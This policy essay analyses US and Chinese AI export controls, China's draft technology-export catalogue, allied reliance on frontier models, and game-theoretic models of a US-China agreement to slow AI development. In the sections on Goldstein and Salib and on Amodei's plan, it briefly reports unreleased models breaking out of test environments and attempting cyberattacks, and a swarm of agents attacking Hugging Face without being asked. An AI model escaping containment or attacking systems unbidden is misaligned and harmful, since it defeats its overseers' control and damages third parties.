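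The first fall in China's lag may have had causes other than a failure of the controls. Chinese laboratories could still use the H800s they had bought before sales stopped. The fall also ended with the arrival of reasoning models, a new method that was still easy to imitate. The later changes have just as many possible causes.

Official claims about distillation go further than this evidence supports. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. SCSP also wants action against distillation, but it acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says benchmarks alone cannot separate them from gains due to copying.

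Some of China's gap may be the ordinary lag of a company that is not in the lead. Amazon can buy any American chip it can afford, yet its Ergo model took 177 days to reach the benchmark level of Fable 5, according to EconoTimes. One American company is too few to estimate the ordinary lag, particularly since Amazon and Moonshot were trying to match different models, but a larger group of unrestricted companies would show how far behind Chinese laboratories might be without any controls.

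Another comparison is between abilities of the same model. American providers sell coding help to most customers but block many requests about hacking. If copying American models contributes a lot to Chinese models, the Chinese models should be furthest behind in the abilities that providers block. Kimi K3 fits this pattern. It was close to the frontier overall but far behind in hacking, and The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason. But hacking may also simply need more training than K3 received, or Moonshot may have held the ability back, as it later did with K3.1 Pro.

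The chip rule of 19 November may offer the best opportunity to measure this delay. Researchers could compare Chinese laboratories that depended on rented foreign chips with those that did not, before and after the rule. Suppose the first group went from six months behind to eleven, and the second from eight to ten. The first group would have lost five months and the second two, so researchers would attribute the extra three months to the rule.

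Even that comparison would have problems. Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation only weeks before the rule, so researchers would also need to know how much each laboratory had relied on distillation. Laboratories that lost their rented chips might buy Chinese ones instead, leaving fewer for the others. This would make the rule's effect look smaller than it was. The researchers would also need records of who had rented which chips, and the laboratories have good reason to hide them.

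## How China and American allies have responded

American restrictions also affect what other governments do. China has begun to draft export controls on its own best models. In June 2026, America's allies found that Washington could cut off their access to American models along with China's.

### Beijing's talks with Chinese laboratories

On 7 July 2026 Reuters disclosed that China's commerce ministry had spent about a month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) carries the report, which relies on three unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said that officials had raised several options:

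- limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open-weight, including some that the companies had not yet released
- making any leak or theft of a company's AI technology an offence under the national security law
- restrictions on who may invest in Chinese AI start-ups

Officials had not settled the details, and the limits might apply only to future models.

Two of the sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos might exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. That fear explains why Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, wants China to develop its own Mythos, but not why Beijing would keep Chinese models from foreigners. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests one reason is that, if a Chinese company published the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos,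 Americans who couldn't get Mythos could use the Chinese model to attack China. They could also use it to attack other countries, which might then blame Beijing for letting the model out.

Trivium, a research firm, says that Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before its release or to decide who could have it. China's registration system for public AI services gives officials little control over model weights that a company publishes for the rest of the world.

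In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a way to fill this gap, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced technology. They could offer the most sensitive frontier models only inside China, or not release them to the public at all. The proposal came before the American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the order cannot have prompted it, though it may have made officials keener on the idea.

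According to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026), Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July. Anthropic's terms already excluded Alibaba, so its staff had no right to use the tool.

### The draft catalogue of October 2026

Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that the talks continued into late July and by then included chip companies. On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a proposal to revise China's catalogue of controlled technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposal would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict exports of 26. Of the 40, 23 concern AI.

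China's prohibited exports include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for defence or critical infrastructure. Models with at least 2 trillion weights, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could face restrictions, according to the Associated Press report *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026). Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed the weight threshold.

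The exemptions are generous. Foreigners could still use any of these models through an app, a website or a programming interface, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and Chinese companies would get simplified licences for their own computing centres abroad. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) says that licences for open-source releases would be automatic. The ministry would still learn of each release, and could later start to examine applications individually.

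The draft resembles the AI Diffusion Rule more than it resembles the June order.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Closed models above 10²⁶ training operations | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2 trillion or more weights, or certain world-leading capabilities |
| Hosted use by foreigners | No new restriction | Needs a licence | No restriction |
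| Open-weight models | Exempt | Outside the order | Exempt once public, with automatic licences for new releases |
| Outcome | BIS never enforced it | Commerce Department withdrew it after 18 days | Consultation ended on 15 November |

The number of weights is a poor measure of what a model can do. If Z.ai's comparison for GLM-5.4 is right, a developer using a similar design might match a model of 2 trillion weights with one of 500 to 700 billion. The Chinese authorities would then have to rely on the draft's provision on world-leading capabilities, and either test models or trust the developers' results.

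Although the catalogue is a draft, exporters have had to register certain technology transfers since the day it appeared. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls this state approval, while *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), calls it registration. A company can register a transfer without an official having judged whether it is safe, and six days would be very little time for a serious security review.

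MiniMax's registration covers some of its recent and forthcoming models, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). A broker's analyst told the Chinese news service that foreign customers had worried about the legal risk of using Chinese models, and that a working procedure should reassure them. Yuyuan Tantian, a state-linked account, said that companies could continue to commercialise their models "as usual", according to Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026). The account has reason to play down a new restriction, but the quick registrations support this claim.

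The ministries do not appear to have published a final catalogue since the consultation closed. A final catalogue would only list technologies, so it would not settle the other ideas from the summer about how to punish theft and who may invest in a start-up.

### Why Beijing both shares and guards its models

Ten days after the Reuters report, Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that China would help other countries develop AI. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) describes an offer to promote China's open-source models abroad, train thousands of AI practitioners in developing countries, and build institutions to govern the technology. Nearly 30 countries joined a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Joining requires little of a government, so the number of members is not evidence of whose models they use.

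Xi also said that China must prevent misuse and "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The commerce ministry used almost the same words in October to justify the draft catalogue. The two policies were therefore closer than the headlines suggested, and China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) presents stricter management and openness as compatible.

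Tan explains that they can serve one strategy, because Beijing wants the rest of the world to find Chinese technology indispensable while keeping its most valuable technology under control. Free models attract users, who may then buy Chinese chips, cloud services and computing equipment. China's exports of computing equipment in June were 53 percent higher by value than a year earlier, and its chip exports were 122 percent higher, though Tan attributes those increases to the worldwide boom in AI investment.

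The draft catalogue gives the ministry more say over transfers of the best models, but largely leaves alone free releases of older models and hosted access to stronger ones. Most buyers do not need the strongest model. A company that sorts invoices, for example, can use an older free model, and China loses little by giving it away. Hosted access to a stronger model earns money and lets the Chinese provider cut off a customer later.

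Catherine Thorbecke, a columnist, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can stop the flow of open models, but is not doing so (The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, 2026). She expects a real cut-off would hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese AI industry. However, Beijing can withhold only the next version from people who have already downloaded a model, so its leverage over them depends on how quickly the one they have becomes inadequate.

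Beijing has not yet had to decide what to do with a Chinese model that clearly equals Mythos. In July four members of ChinaTalk's staff estimated how it would treat one:

- **Limited release first.** Ministries and trusted companies would get the model before the public, as under Project Glasswing. Three of the four gave this 45 to 65 percent.
- **Ordinary release.** The same three gave this 20 to 45 percent.
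- **Secret government use.** The same three gave this 10 to 20 percent. The fourth thought it the most likely outcome, at 45 percent, citing China's history of secret strategic projects.

These are informed guesses, and they disagree. In October, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro without its full hacking ability, which fell somewhere between the first two. It is unclear whether officials asked for this.

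### Do tighter controls tie Chinese firms to the state?

Charles Sun makes a broader argument against American policy. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter controls strengthen the Chinese system they are supposed to weaken. He describes a loop:

1. American controls make foreign chips scarce in China.
2. Chinese firms rely more on domestic chips, which local governments subsidise.
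3. Firms that depend on subsidised computing have more reason to follow the state's priorities.
4. To meet the performance targets that bring further state support, they acquire capabilities by any available route, including distillation of American models.

Washington responds to the distillation with tighter controls, and the loop starts again.

Sun's best evidence is that the subsidies favour Chinese chips. Hangzhou refunds 30 percent of a firm's computing costs if it uses Chinese chips and 20 percent if it does not. The Yizhuang development zone in Beijing refunds 40 and 30 percent. A firm in Yizhuang therefore pays 60 percent of the bill for Chinese chips and 70 percent for foreign ones, so Chinese chips are cheaper unless the same work costs over about 17 percent more on them before the refund.

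But the sums are small for a frontier laboratory. Yizhuang's scheme has 100 million yuan a year, roughly $14 million, and no firm can receive more than 20 million. Shenzhen's first vouchers were worth nearly 200 million yuan in total and went to about 40 firms, an average of 5 million each. By comparison, DeepSeek reportedly had chips worth about $1 billion in early 2025. These programmes could easily influence a start-up, but they cannot determine where DeepSeek or Alibaba trains its largest model.

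The second step of the loop has also been weaker than Sun suggests. Laboratories that rented American chips in South-East Asia could rely less on Chinese hardware, at least until BIS's rule of November 2026. Sun's argument is therefore more useful for forecasting the effects of the newest controls than for explaining those of the older ones.

Sun admits that the loop would stop if Chinese chips became too weak to train competitive models, leaving firms dependent on the state for inadequate computing power. In May he thought that controls had not yet brought firms to that point. Moonshot reportedly expects delays without rented American chips, which suggests that at least one laboratory may be close to it.

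The Chinese government can also keep a company tied to China without subsidizing it. Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore, took American investment and built its product on American models such as Claude. After Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy it for $2 billion, Beijing stopped its co-founders from leaving China, and in April 2026 it ordered the parties to withdraw from the deal. Sun treats this kind of intervention as the threat that backs up the subsidies. The case is also evidence against attributing too much of China's response to the chip controls, because Beijing could have blocked the sale even without a chip shortage.

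A common reply to arguments like Sun's is that China was seeking self-reliance long before October 2022. Sun's own history supports this, since he dates China's use of market barriers and selective subsidies to the early 2000s and says that it used them for solar power, electric cars and semiconductors. China had been subsidising chipmaking for years before the American controls and would probably have continued without them.

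Beijing sought self-reliance in chips before the controls, but after two decades of industrial policy Chinese companies still bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia. Chinese suppliers gained most of their present share after the controls began. The controls very likely gave them customers that subsidies alone had failed to win.

Sun would keep the controls, which he credits with raising Chinese costs and preserving part of the American lead. He would add policies that attract AI researchers to the United States and allied countries, because about 47 percent of the world's top researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. Orders like the one in June, which locked foreign employees out of their own company's models, work against that goal.

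### How Chinese scholars read the American restrictions

Three days after the June order, Yao Xu and Guo Borui of Fudan University in Shanghai published *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), which focuses on Anthropic rather than China. The paper discusses the order alongside Dario Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the day before the order. Yao and Guo argue that Amodei's proposals suit Anthropic's business as well as public safety. They say compulsory tests would be a small burden for Anthropic, which already tests its models, but a larger one for start-ups, universities and open-source developers. They also say his warnings would help the company present itself to investors as responsible before a possible share sale.

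The point about tests is weaker than it looks, because Amodei would apply them only to models above a compute threshold, and most start-ups and universities are far below it. The point would be stronger if legislators left the threshold unchanged while training runs grew.

Yao and Guo also think that Amodei was trying to repair relations with the Trump administration. They note that he proposed banning only the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, although such weapons are just as dangerous abroad. This is a fair criticism of the proposal, but it is less convincing as evidence that he was courting the administration, because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for such weapons and had suffered for it.

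The Chinese conclusion about the June order is more persuasive. A company that asks the state to treat AI as a matter of national security may find the state's powers used against its own products. Anthropic wanted tighter controls on China and instead had to withdraw its own best models. Some American observers drew much the same conclusion at the time.

Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, defends China's technology restrictions by pointing to those of other countries. He told the Global Times that certain countries restrict Chinese research while also forcing Chinese companies, directly or indirectly, to hand over technology. He thinks a catalogue of controlled technologies stops foreigners from "cherry-picking" the most advanced ones, and adds that the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and South Korea all manage technology exports.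 This argument is awkward for Beijing, which has denounced American chip controls as a blockade. If export controls are normal, China can object only to how widely Washington applies them.

### Frontier models as part of national defence

America's allies have a different problem, because they depend on models they had not expected to lose. Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's defence against hacking. They cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which tested public models on a simulated attack against a company. Over eighteen months, the best models went from almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. Defenders may need similar models to find flaws before attackers do. If so, a foreign government could weaken another country's defences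 at a few days' notice by withdrawing the models.

Woodward and Rogoyski are cautious about how urgent the danger is, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failures such as unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. A hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June was probably no easier to break into the following week. They expect the danger to grow as models improve.

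The obvious remedy is for each country to build its own frontier model, but few can afford to. The cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. At those rates, a country that took three years to build a model would need 8 to 43 times today's budget to match the leaders when it finished. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore propose a combination of more modest measures:

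- negotiated guarantees of access to foreign models
- running models on computers inside the country, even if a foreign company trained them
- open-weight models as a hedge against losing access to closed ones
- capability shared among countries in a region
- long-term development of skilled staff
- continued investment in basic security

A guarantee of access would have to come from the US government. Businesses and governments in allied countries had agreements with Anthropic in June, but the agreements gave them no remedy when the Commerce Department intervened. A promise from one administration might not bind the next unless Congress wrote it into law.

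Running a model on domestic servers gives an ally stronger protection against losing access, since nobody abroad can switch them off. But the developer of a closed model would have to let the weights leave its own computers, and American officials would have good reason to worry about theft. Allies might get older models this way more easily than the newest ones.

Open-weight models avoid this problem, and Hugging Face's staff have already used one for defence. But a reserve of downloaded models goes out of date, and Kimi K3 would have been a limited replacement for Mythos 5 even when new.

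Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. Later events support their point about political exposure. Beijing has proposed licences for China's largest models, and Congress has considered barring Chinese models from American government and defence work. An ally that built its defences on the Chinese model Kimi could lose access to future versions if Beijing withholds a licence, or lose business with the Pentagon if Congress passes a ban.

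Countries can improve their basic security without anyone's permission. Doing so helps more than any other measure against the intrusions that already happen, and it remains useful if a country later loses access to a frontier model. But it cannot find the unknown flaws that Mythos finds.

### What allies and customers did after June

Britain kept cooperating with the United States on model testing after losing access to Anthropic's models. Less than six weeks after the June order interrupted British work on those models, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. This cooperation does not mean that British officials were content to keep relying on American models.

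There is little evidence that customers moved to Chinese models because of the order. Chinese models were gaining users on OpenRouter long before June, and Trivium China says they have succeeded abroad because they are cheap and good enough for many low-risk tasks. Thorbecke describes start-ups and research institutions that came to depend on them over about two years.

Any effect of the order is hard to isolate because Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. If foreign companies used more Chinese models that month, they may have been reacting to a better product. It would be useful to compare American and foreign customers who did similar work before June. Both groups lost Fable 5 and could use Kimi K3, but only the foreign customers had reason to think that Washington might single them out again.

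Since October those customers have had to consider Beijing's intentions as well. A German manufacturer that replaced Claude with a hosted Chinese model would still depend on a foreign provider and a foreign government. If it downloaded the weights instead, it could keep using that version whatever Washington or Beijing did, as long as it had the chips.

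## Leverage for a later agreement, and obstacles to one

Restrictions on chips and models may also affect whether the United States and China can later agree to slow AI development or make it safer. The restrictions make racing less attractive to China and give Washington something to offer in negotiations. But they make Beijing doubt American intentions, and their bargaining value falls as Chinese companies find substitutes. The two governments discussed AI at several meetings in 2026, with modest results so far.

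### A bargaining example

In this invented example, Washington wants China to sign an agreement that slows AI development in both countries. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to China.

| | Restrictions in force | Restrictions lifted |
|---|---|---|
| China keeps racing | 30 | 40 |
| China signs and complies | 25 | 35 |

Without restrictions, China would race, because 40 is better than 35. It would also race if it expected the restrictions to stay whatever it did, because 30 is better than 25. It signs only if it is under restriction and thinks that signing will probably end the restriction. If p is the chance that Washington lifts the restrictions after China signs, then signing is worth

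25 × (1 − p) + 35 × p = 25 + 10p

which is more than 30 only if p is above 50 percent.

If Chinese chipmakers improve and racing under restriction becomes worth 34, China signs only when it thinks the chance that Washington will lift the restrictions is above 90 percent. If that value were 35 or more, China would refuse even if it were certain that Washington would keep its word.

The 90 percent figure is a little too high, because better Chinese chips would also make the restrictions less harmful to China after signing. If the chips raised the value of signing under restriction from 25 to 29, the threshold would be about 83 percent, still far above the original 50.

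The terms of the agreement matter as much as trust. An agreement that froze both countries where they stood would leave China in second place for good. If signing was worth 35 to China with the restrictions lifted, and the freeze cut that to 29, China would refuse even if it fully trusted Washington, because it could get 30 by racing. Washington would then have to offer better terms, such as letting China catch up to an agreed level before both countries slowed down.

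Estimates of when China will have substitutes suggest how long the leverage might last. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their notes from the July World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) mention congressional projections that China will be able to make chips equivalent to the H200 in 2028. Their Chinese contacts thought usable extreme ultraviolet machines were about five years away. If both estimates are right, Washington will lose leverage over H200-class chips well before it loses leverage over chipmaking equipment.

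### Making an offer that China can believe

Washington needs to be able to lift a restriction and restore it if China breaks the agreement. This is much easier with hosted access, which a provider can end within hours, and with rented computing power, which a data centre can stop supplying when the contract runs out. An H200 chip keeps working once it is in China, and nobody can recall published weights. Hosted access and rented computing power are therefore better concessions to offer than chips or weights, although Chinese negotiators may want chips and weights because Washington could not take them back.

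China also has to know what it must do to get a restriction lifted. American policy has rarely made this clear. Lutnick gave no reasons in his June letter to Anthropic, and China could satisfy the stated aim of the November chip rule only by giving up. A restriction with bargaining value would state conditions for lifting it, such as limits on the largest training runs and access for inspectors.

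The hardest part is convincing China that Washington will lift the restrictions once China complies. If American officials mainly want to stay ahead, they will be tempted to keep the restrictions after China has slowed down. Beijing can see this, and Washington has reversed itself on chips so often that even a plausible promise to lift the restrictions would not assure China that they would stay lifted.

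Congress could make the policy steadier by writing it into law. Graylin and colleagues mention the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would codify tighter controls on exports of advanced AI chips to countries of concern. A law would show that the restrictions will last if China refuses to negotiate. It would also make a president's promise to lift them less believable, because Congress would have to agree. To address this, the law could let the president suspend the controls after certifying that China had met stated conditions.

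### Goldstein and Salib's threat of throttling

In October 2026, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed using the threat of restrictions as leverage. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had just called for slower frontier development, after several unreleased models had broken out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will reject any slowdown that keeps it in second place permanently, so Washington should aim for a mutual deal and be prepared to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get one.

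Threatening new restrictions differs from offering to lift existing ones because China has to believe both the threat and the promise to leave it alone if it signs. Suppose, in the example, that there are no restrictions yet, and Washington says it will impose them unless China signs. If China thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Washington will carry out the threat, racing is worth 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32. Signing is then better only if China thinks it has more than a 70 percent chance of being left alone afterwards. If China puts the threat at 60 percent, the required chance of being left alone rises to 90 percent. If China thinks the threat is less likely than not to be carried out, racing is better even if China fully trusts the promise.

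The real situation lies between these two cases, since Washington already restricts some chips and could restrict more. Having imposed restrictions before, Washington is more believable when it threatens further ones and less believable when it promises to stop.

Goldstein and Salib put much less weight on pressure in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). They compared AI competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent with all ten miles to go, might reasonably run. Two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race, because each has a good chance of dying and neither needs the prize. They concluded that if DeepSeek had shown the United States and China to be close, both had less reason to race.

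Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that a lead in AI may become more valuable the larger it gets. A country with slightly better AI could use it to grow faster or build still better AI, and so pull further ahead. They accept that this makes racing worthwhile for a country that is already well ahead. But two countries that are nearly level gain least from each extra effort, and each can cancel the other's gains by matching its spending.

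The argument implies that a successful restriction would make China keener on a deal but the United States less keen, because it would widen the American lead. Anthropic claims that a large lead makes useful safety talks more likely, but it considers only China's incentives, not those of the United States. In September 2026, for example, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

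### The joint laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (April 2025), Goldstein and Salib start from the danger that a country falling behind might attack before its rival gains permanent military superiority. They reject disarmament as a solution because, while giving up missiles frees money for schools, giving up frontier AI also means giving up new medicines and economic growth.

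They note that a model can be copied at almost no cost, so the leading country could end the race by giving its best model to the other. The trouble is that it might share a weaker model and keep a better one secret. Their answer is a joint laboratory, formed by merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one:

1. Both governments would put enough money and computing power into the laboratory to keep it the best in the world.
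2. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version.
3. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a country with far fewer copies of the same model would still be far weaker.

This is the opposite of "small yard, high fence", since the most valuable model would be the one that both countries shared. Persuading Washington to accept the third step would be especially hard. If the United States had 11 times as much computing power as China, as in an estimate Anthropic cited for 2026, equal shares would require it to hand over about 45 percent of its computing power.

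The laboratory would also solve only part of the secrecy problem. It has to remain the best in the world, and neither government could be sure of that without knowing what the other's remaining laboratories were doing. Inspectors would have less to look for, though, since they could ignore ordinary models and search only for one better than the laboratory's.

The joint laboratory and the threat of throttling are both meant to keep either country from dominating the other. In 2025 Goldstein and Salib argued that both governments should want this out of self-interest. Their 2026 essay assumes that China may need some pressure. That pressure would defeat its purpose if Beijing saw throttling as an attempt to win the race, which is how Chinese officials already describe American chip controls.

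### Where China enters Amodei's plan

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei gave two reasons for slowing AI development. AI had begun to speed up the development of newer AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability would greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making models do what people intend. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make them safe.

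His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so they would need their governments' help.
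3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The plan involves China only in the third step. The steps need not happen strictly in order, but Anthropic committed itself to the first one alone, and the second concerns only democracies, so much of the plan could go ahead without China. But American companies would then be slowing down while Chinese companies were free to catch up, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep powerful chips from China in the meantime.

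In November Amodei described the third step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls". He proposed American legislation with five elements, including embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators.

If Washington does not offer to lift its export controls, p is zero in the invented example. China would then refuse a deal worth 25, because racing is worth 30, unless it had another reason to sign. A real fear of losing control of AI could be that reason. If a safer world added 6 to the value of signing, China would sign with every restriction still in place.

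Amodei's plan depends on Beijing wanting a slowdown for its own sake, while Goldstein and Salib's depends on Beijing wanting to avoid throttling. Amodei's plan would preserve the American lead, but it gives Washington nothing to offer a Chinese government that thinks the danger is small or that warnings about it are an excuse to hold China back.

### Verifying compliance

Once Washington has lifted its restrictions, China has a reason to cheat. In the example, a secret race without restrictions is worth 40 to China and compliance only 35. Suppose Washington restores the restrictions as soon as inspectors catch a secret race. China then complies only if the chance of being caught is above 50 percent. If Chinese substitutes have made racing under restriction worth 34, China has less to lose from being caught, and that chance would have to be above 83 percent.

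Better Chinese chips therefore make an agreement harder to sign and harder to enforce:

| | Racing under restriction is worth 30 | Racing under restriction is worth 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of lifting needed for China to sign | Over 50% | Over 90% |
| Chance of detection needed for China to comply | Over 50% | Over 83% |

In their March 2025 essay, Goldstein and Salib cite New START, under which the United States and Russia cut their nuclear forces and checked each other's compliance. The checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib think AI is like nuclear weapons in one way that would help inspectors, because the strongest systems will probably need very large industrial sites that are hard to hide.

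A site may be easy to find, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether it is being used to train a new model or serve an old one. A limit on the size of training runs would also go out of date, like the compute limit in the AI Diffusion Rule. Inspectors who tested only published models would miss any models a laboratory kept for itself, such as Moonshot's stronger version of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

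Embedded evaluators could see much more, because they would know what a laboratory was training and why. But Beijing would have to let foreigners, or Chinese evaluators whom Washington trusted, work inside DeepSeek or Alibaba. The United States would presumably have to accept similar evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic, where officials already worry that China will steal model weights. Amodei's first step is therefore much easier within one country than between two rivals.

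Technical tools might reduce the need for such access. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other, as it did in nuclear agreements. One option is to monitor computing through the chips, which would be easier if Chinese laboratories used chips that both governments could examine. Each laboratory that moves to Huawei's chips makes this monitoring harder, unless Beijing agrees to build it into those chips too. Restrictions that push China towards its own chips can therefore weaken a later agreement even if they create no hostility.

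Verification tools will take time to develop, so there is reason to start before an agreement exists. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. In August, the think tank IFP recommended that American officials use their dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to check compliance. This work would not commit either side to slowing down, and engineers could do some of it while the restrictions stayed in place.

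### What Chinese participants asked for in Shanghai

Alvin Graylin, the Stanford fellow who favours keeping American models open to the world, asked Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference what they wanted from the United States. Graylin and colleagues rank the answers by how often and how strongly people raised them:

1. Removal of Chinese companies from American sanctions, export-control and risk lists. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against listings that they considered unjustified.
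2. Access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Participants thought this more achievable than access to extreme ultraviolet machines.
3. Joint investment in the United States and in AI infrastructure in developing countries.
4. Restraint on both sides in competitive practices. Beijing signalled that it would press Chinese companies to compete less aggressively abroad.

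Tariffs had dropped down the list of complaints. Huawei was missing from the first request because it had accepted that its listing was permanent.

These are reports of conversations with unnamed people, and Graylin already thought American restrictions had gone too far. But the requests are specific, and some are small enough to try. He suggests removing a few non-sensitive companies from the lists on stated conditions, with the option of relisting them.

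A pilot of this kind addresses the main weakness in the bargaining example, which is that China must guess whether Washington will keep its word. Many of Graylin's contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. A small concession that Washington had already delivered might persuade them more than a promise of a large one. Little would be lost if the pilot failed.

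Choosing which companies to remove from a list would be difficult. Alibaba is among those asking for relief, but Anthropic accuses it of copying Claude more than any other company has. A president who removed Alibaba would face attacks in Congress over that accusation. A less prominent company would be a safer choice, but Beijing would learn less from its removal about what Washington would do for an important one.

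Graylin sets out objections to his own proposal. Under each request, Beijing would give up little and Washington a good deal, since a company removed from a list may gain real capability while Washington gains only goodwill. China might also use joint safety work to win acceptance for its controls on political content. Graylin thinks the sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong to conclude that nothing useful could follow. He considers an arrangement worthwhile if it improves on the present situation and gives each side a new way to check on the other. He worries more that Washington lacks both the officials to carry out a technical agreement and the political support to sustain it.

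### Do compute limits weaken safety work?

Several Chinese participants told Graylin that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let their laboratories have more computing power. They said that laboratories short of chips can devote less computing power to testing and are more likely to cut corners.

This makes some sense. Testing competes for chips with training and customer service, and a laboratory short of chips will probably first cut work that neither earns money nor satisfies a regulator.

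But Graylin also found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules rather than as research they would pursue anyway. A laboratory with that attitude would probably use extra chips for its next model. The current limits also leave room for testing. A Chinese company can rent up to about 760 H200s in one data centre without triggering the customer test in the November chip rule. That is enough to run eleven copies of Kimi K3 at once, at Moonshot's recommended minimum of 64 chips per copy. A serious testing programme needs more than that, but nobody has shown that a shortage of chips is what stops laboratories from publishing safety results.

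Washington could check the Chinese laboratories' complaint by offering computing power only for tests. A neutral organisation could run the chips, receive models from Chinese developers and return the results. If the laboratories used the offer, their complaint would look more convincing, while ignoring it would give American officials a good answer to the complaint.

The chances of an agreement also depend on which dangers China takes seriously. Graylin found Chinese regulators mainly concerned with information security and political content, and he expects proposals about losing control of AI to get little support. He thinks China would be more receptive to joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for hacking or for biological and chemical weapons. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw a major change since 2025. He described a growing network of Chinese safety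 institutions and thought the Shanghai AI Laboratory was becoming a capable evaluator of frontier models, though it had no evident legal power to demand access to companies' models before release.

Their impressions can both be right, since researchers may worry about a danger long before officials act on it. Amodei's plan depends heavily on which group decides China's position, because it works only if the Chinese government values a slowdown even while under restrictions.

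Participants also suggested a form of cooperation that requires less agreement, in which the United States and China would keep their own rules but share definitions of an AI incident, a format for reports and thresholds for sending them. The precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose navies expected to remain adversaries. Several people independently proposed an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

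### The talks of 2026

The two presidents met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. AI was on the agenda each time.

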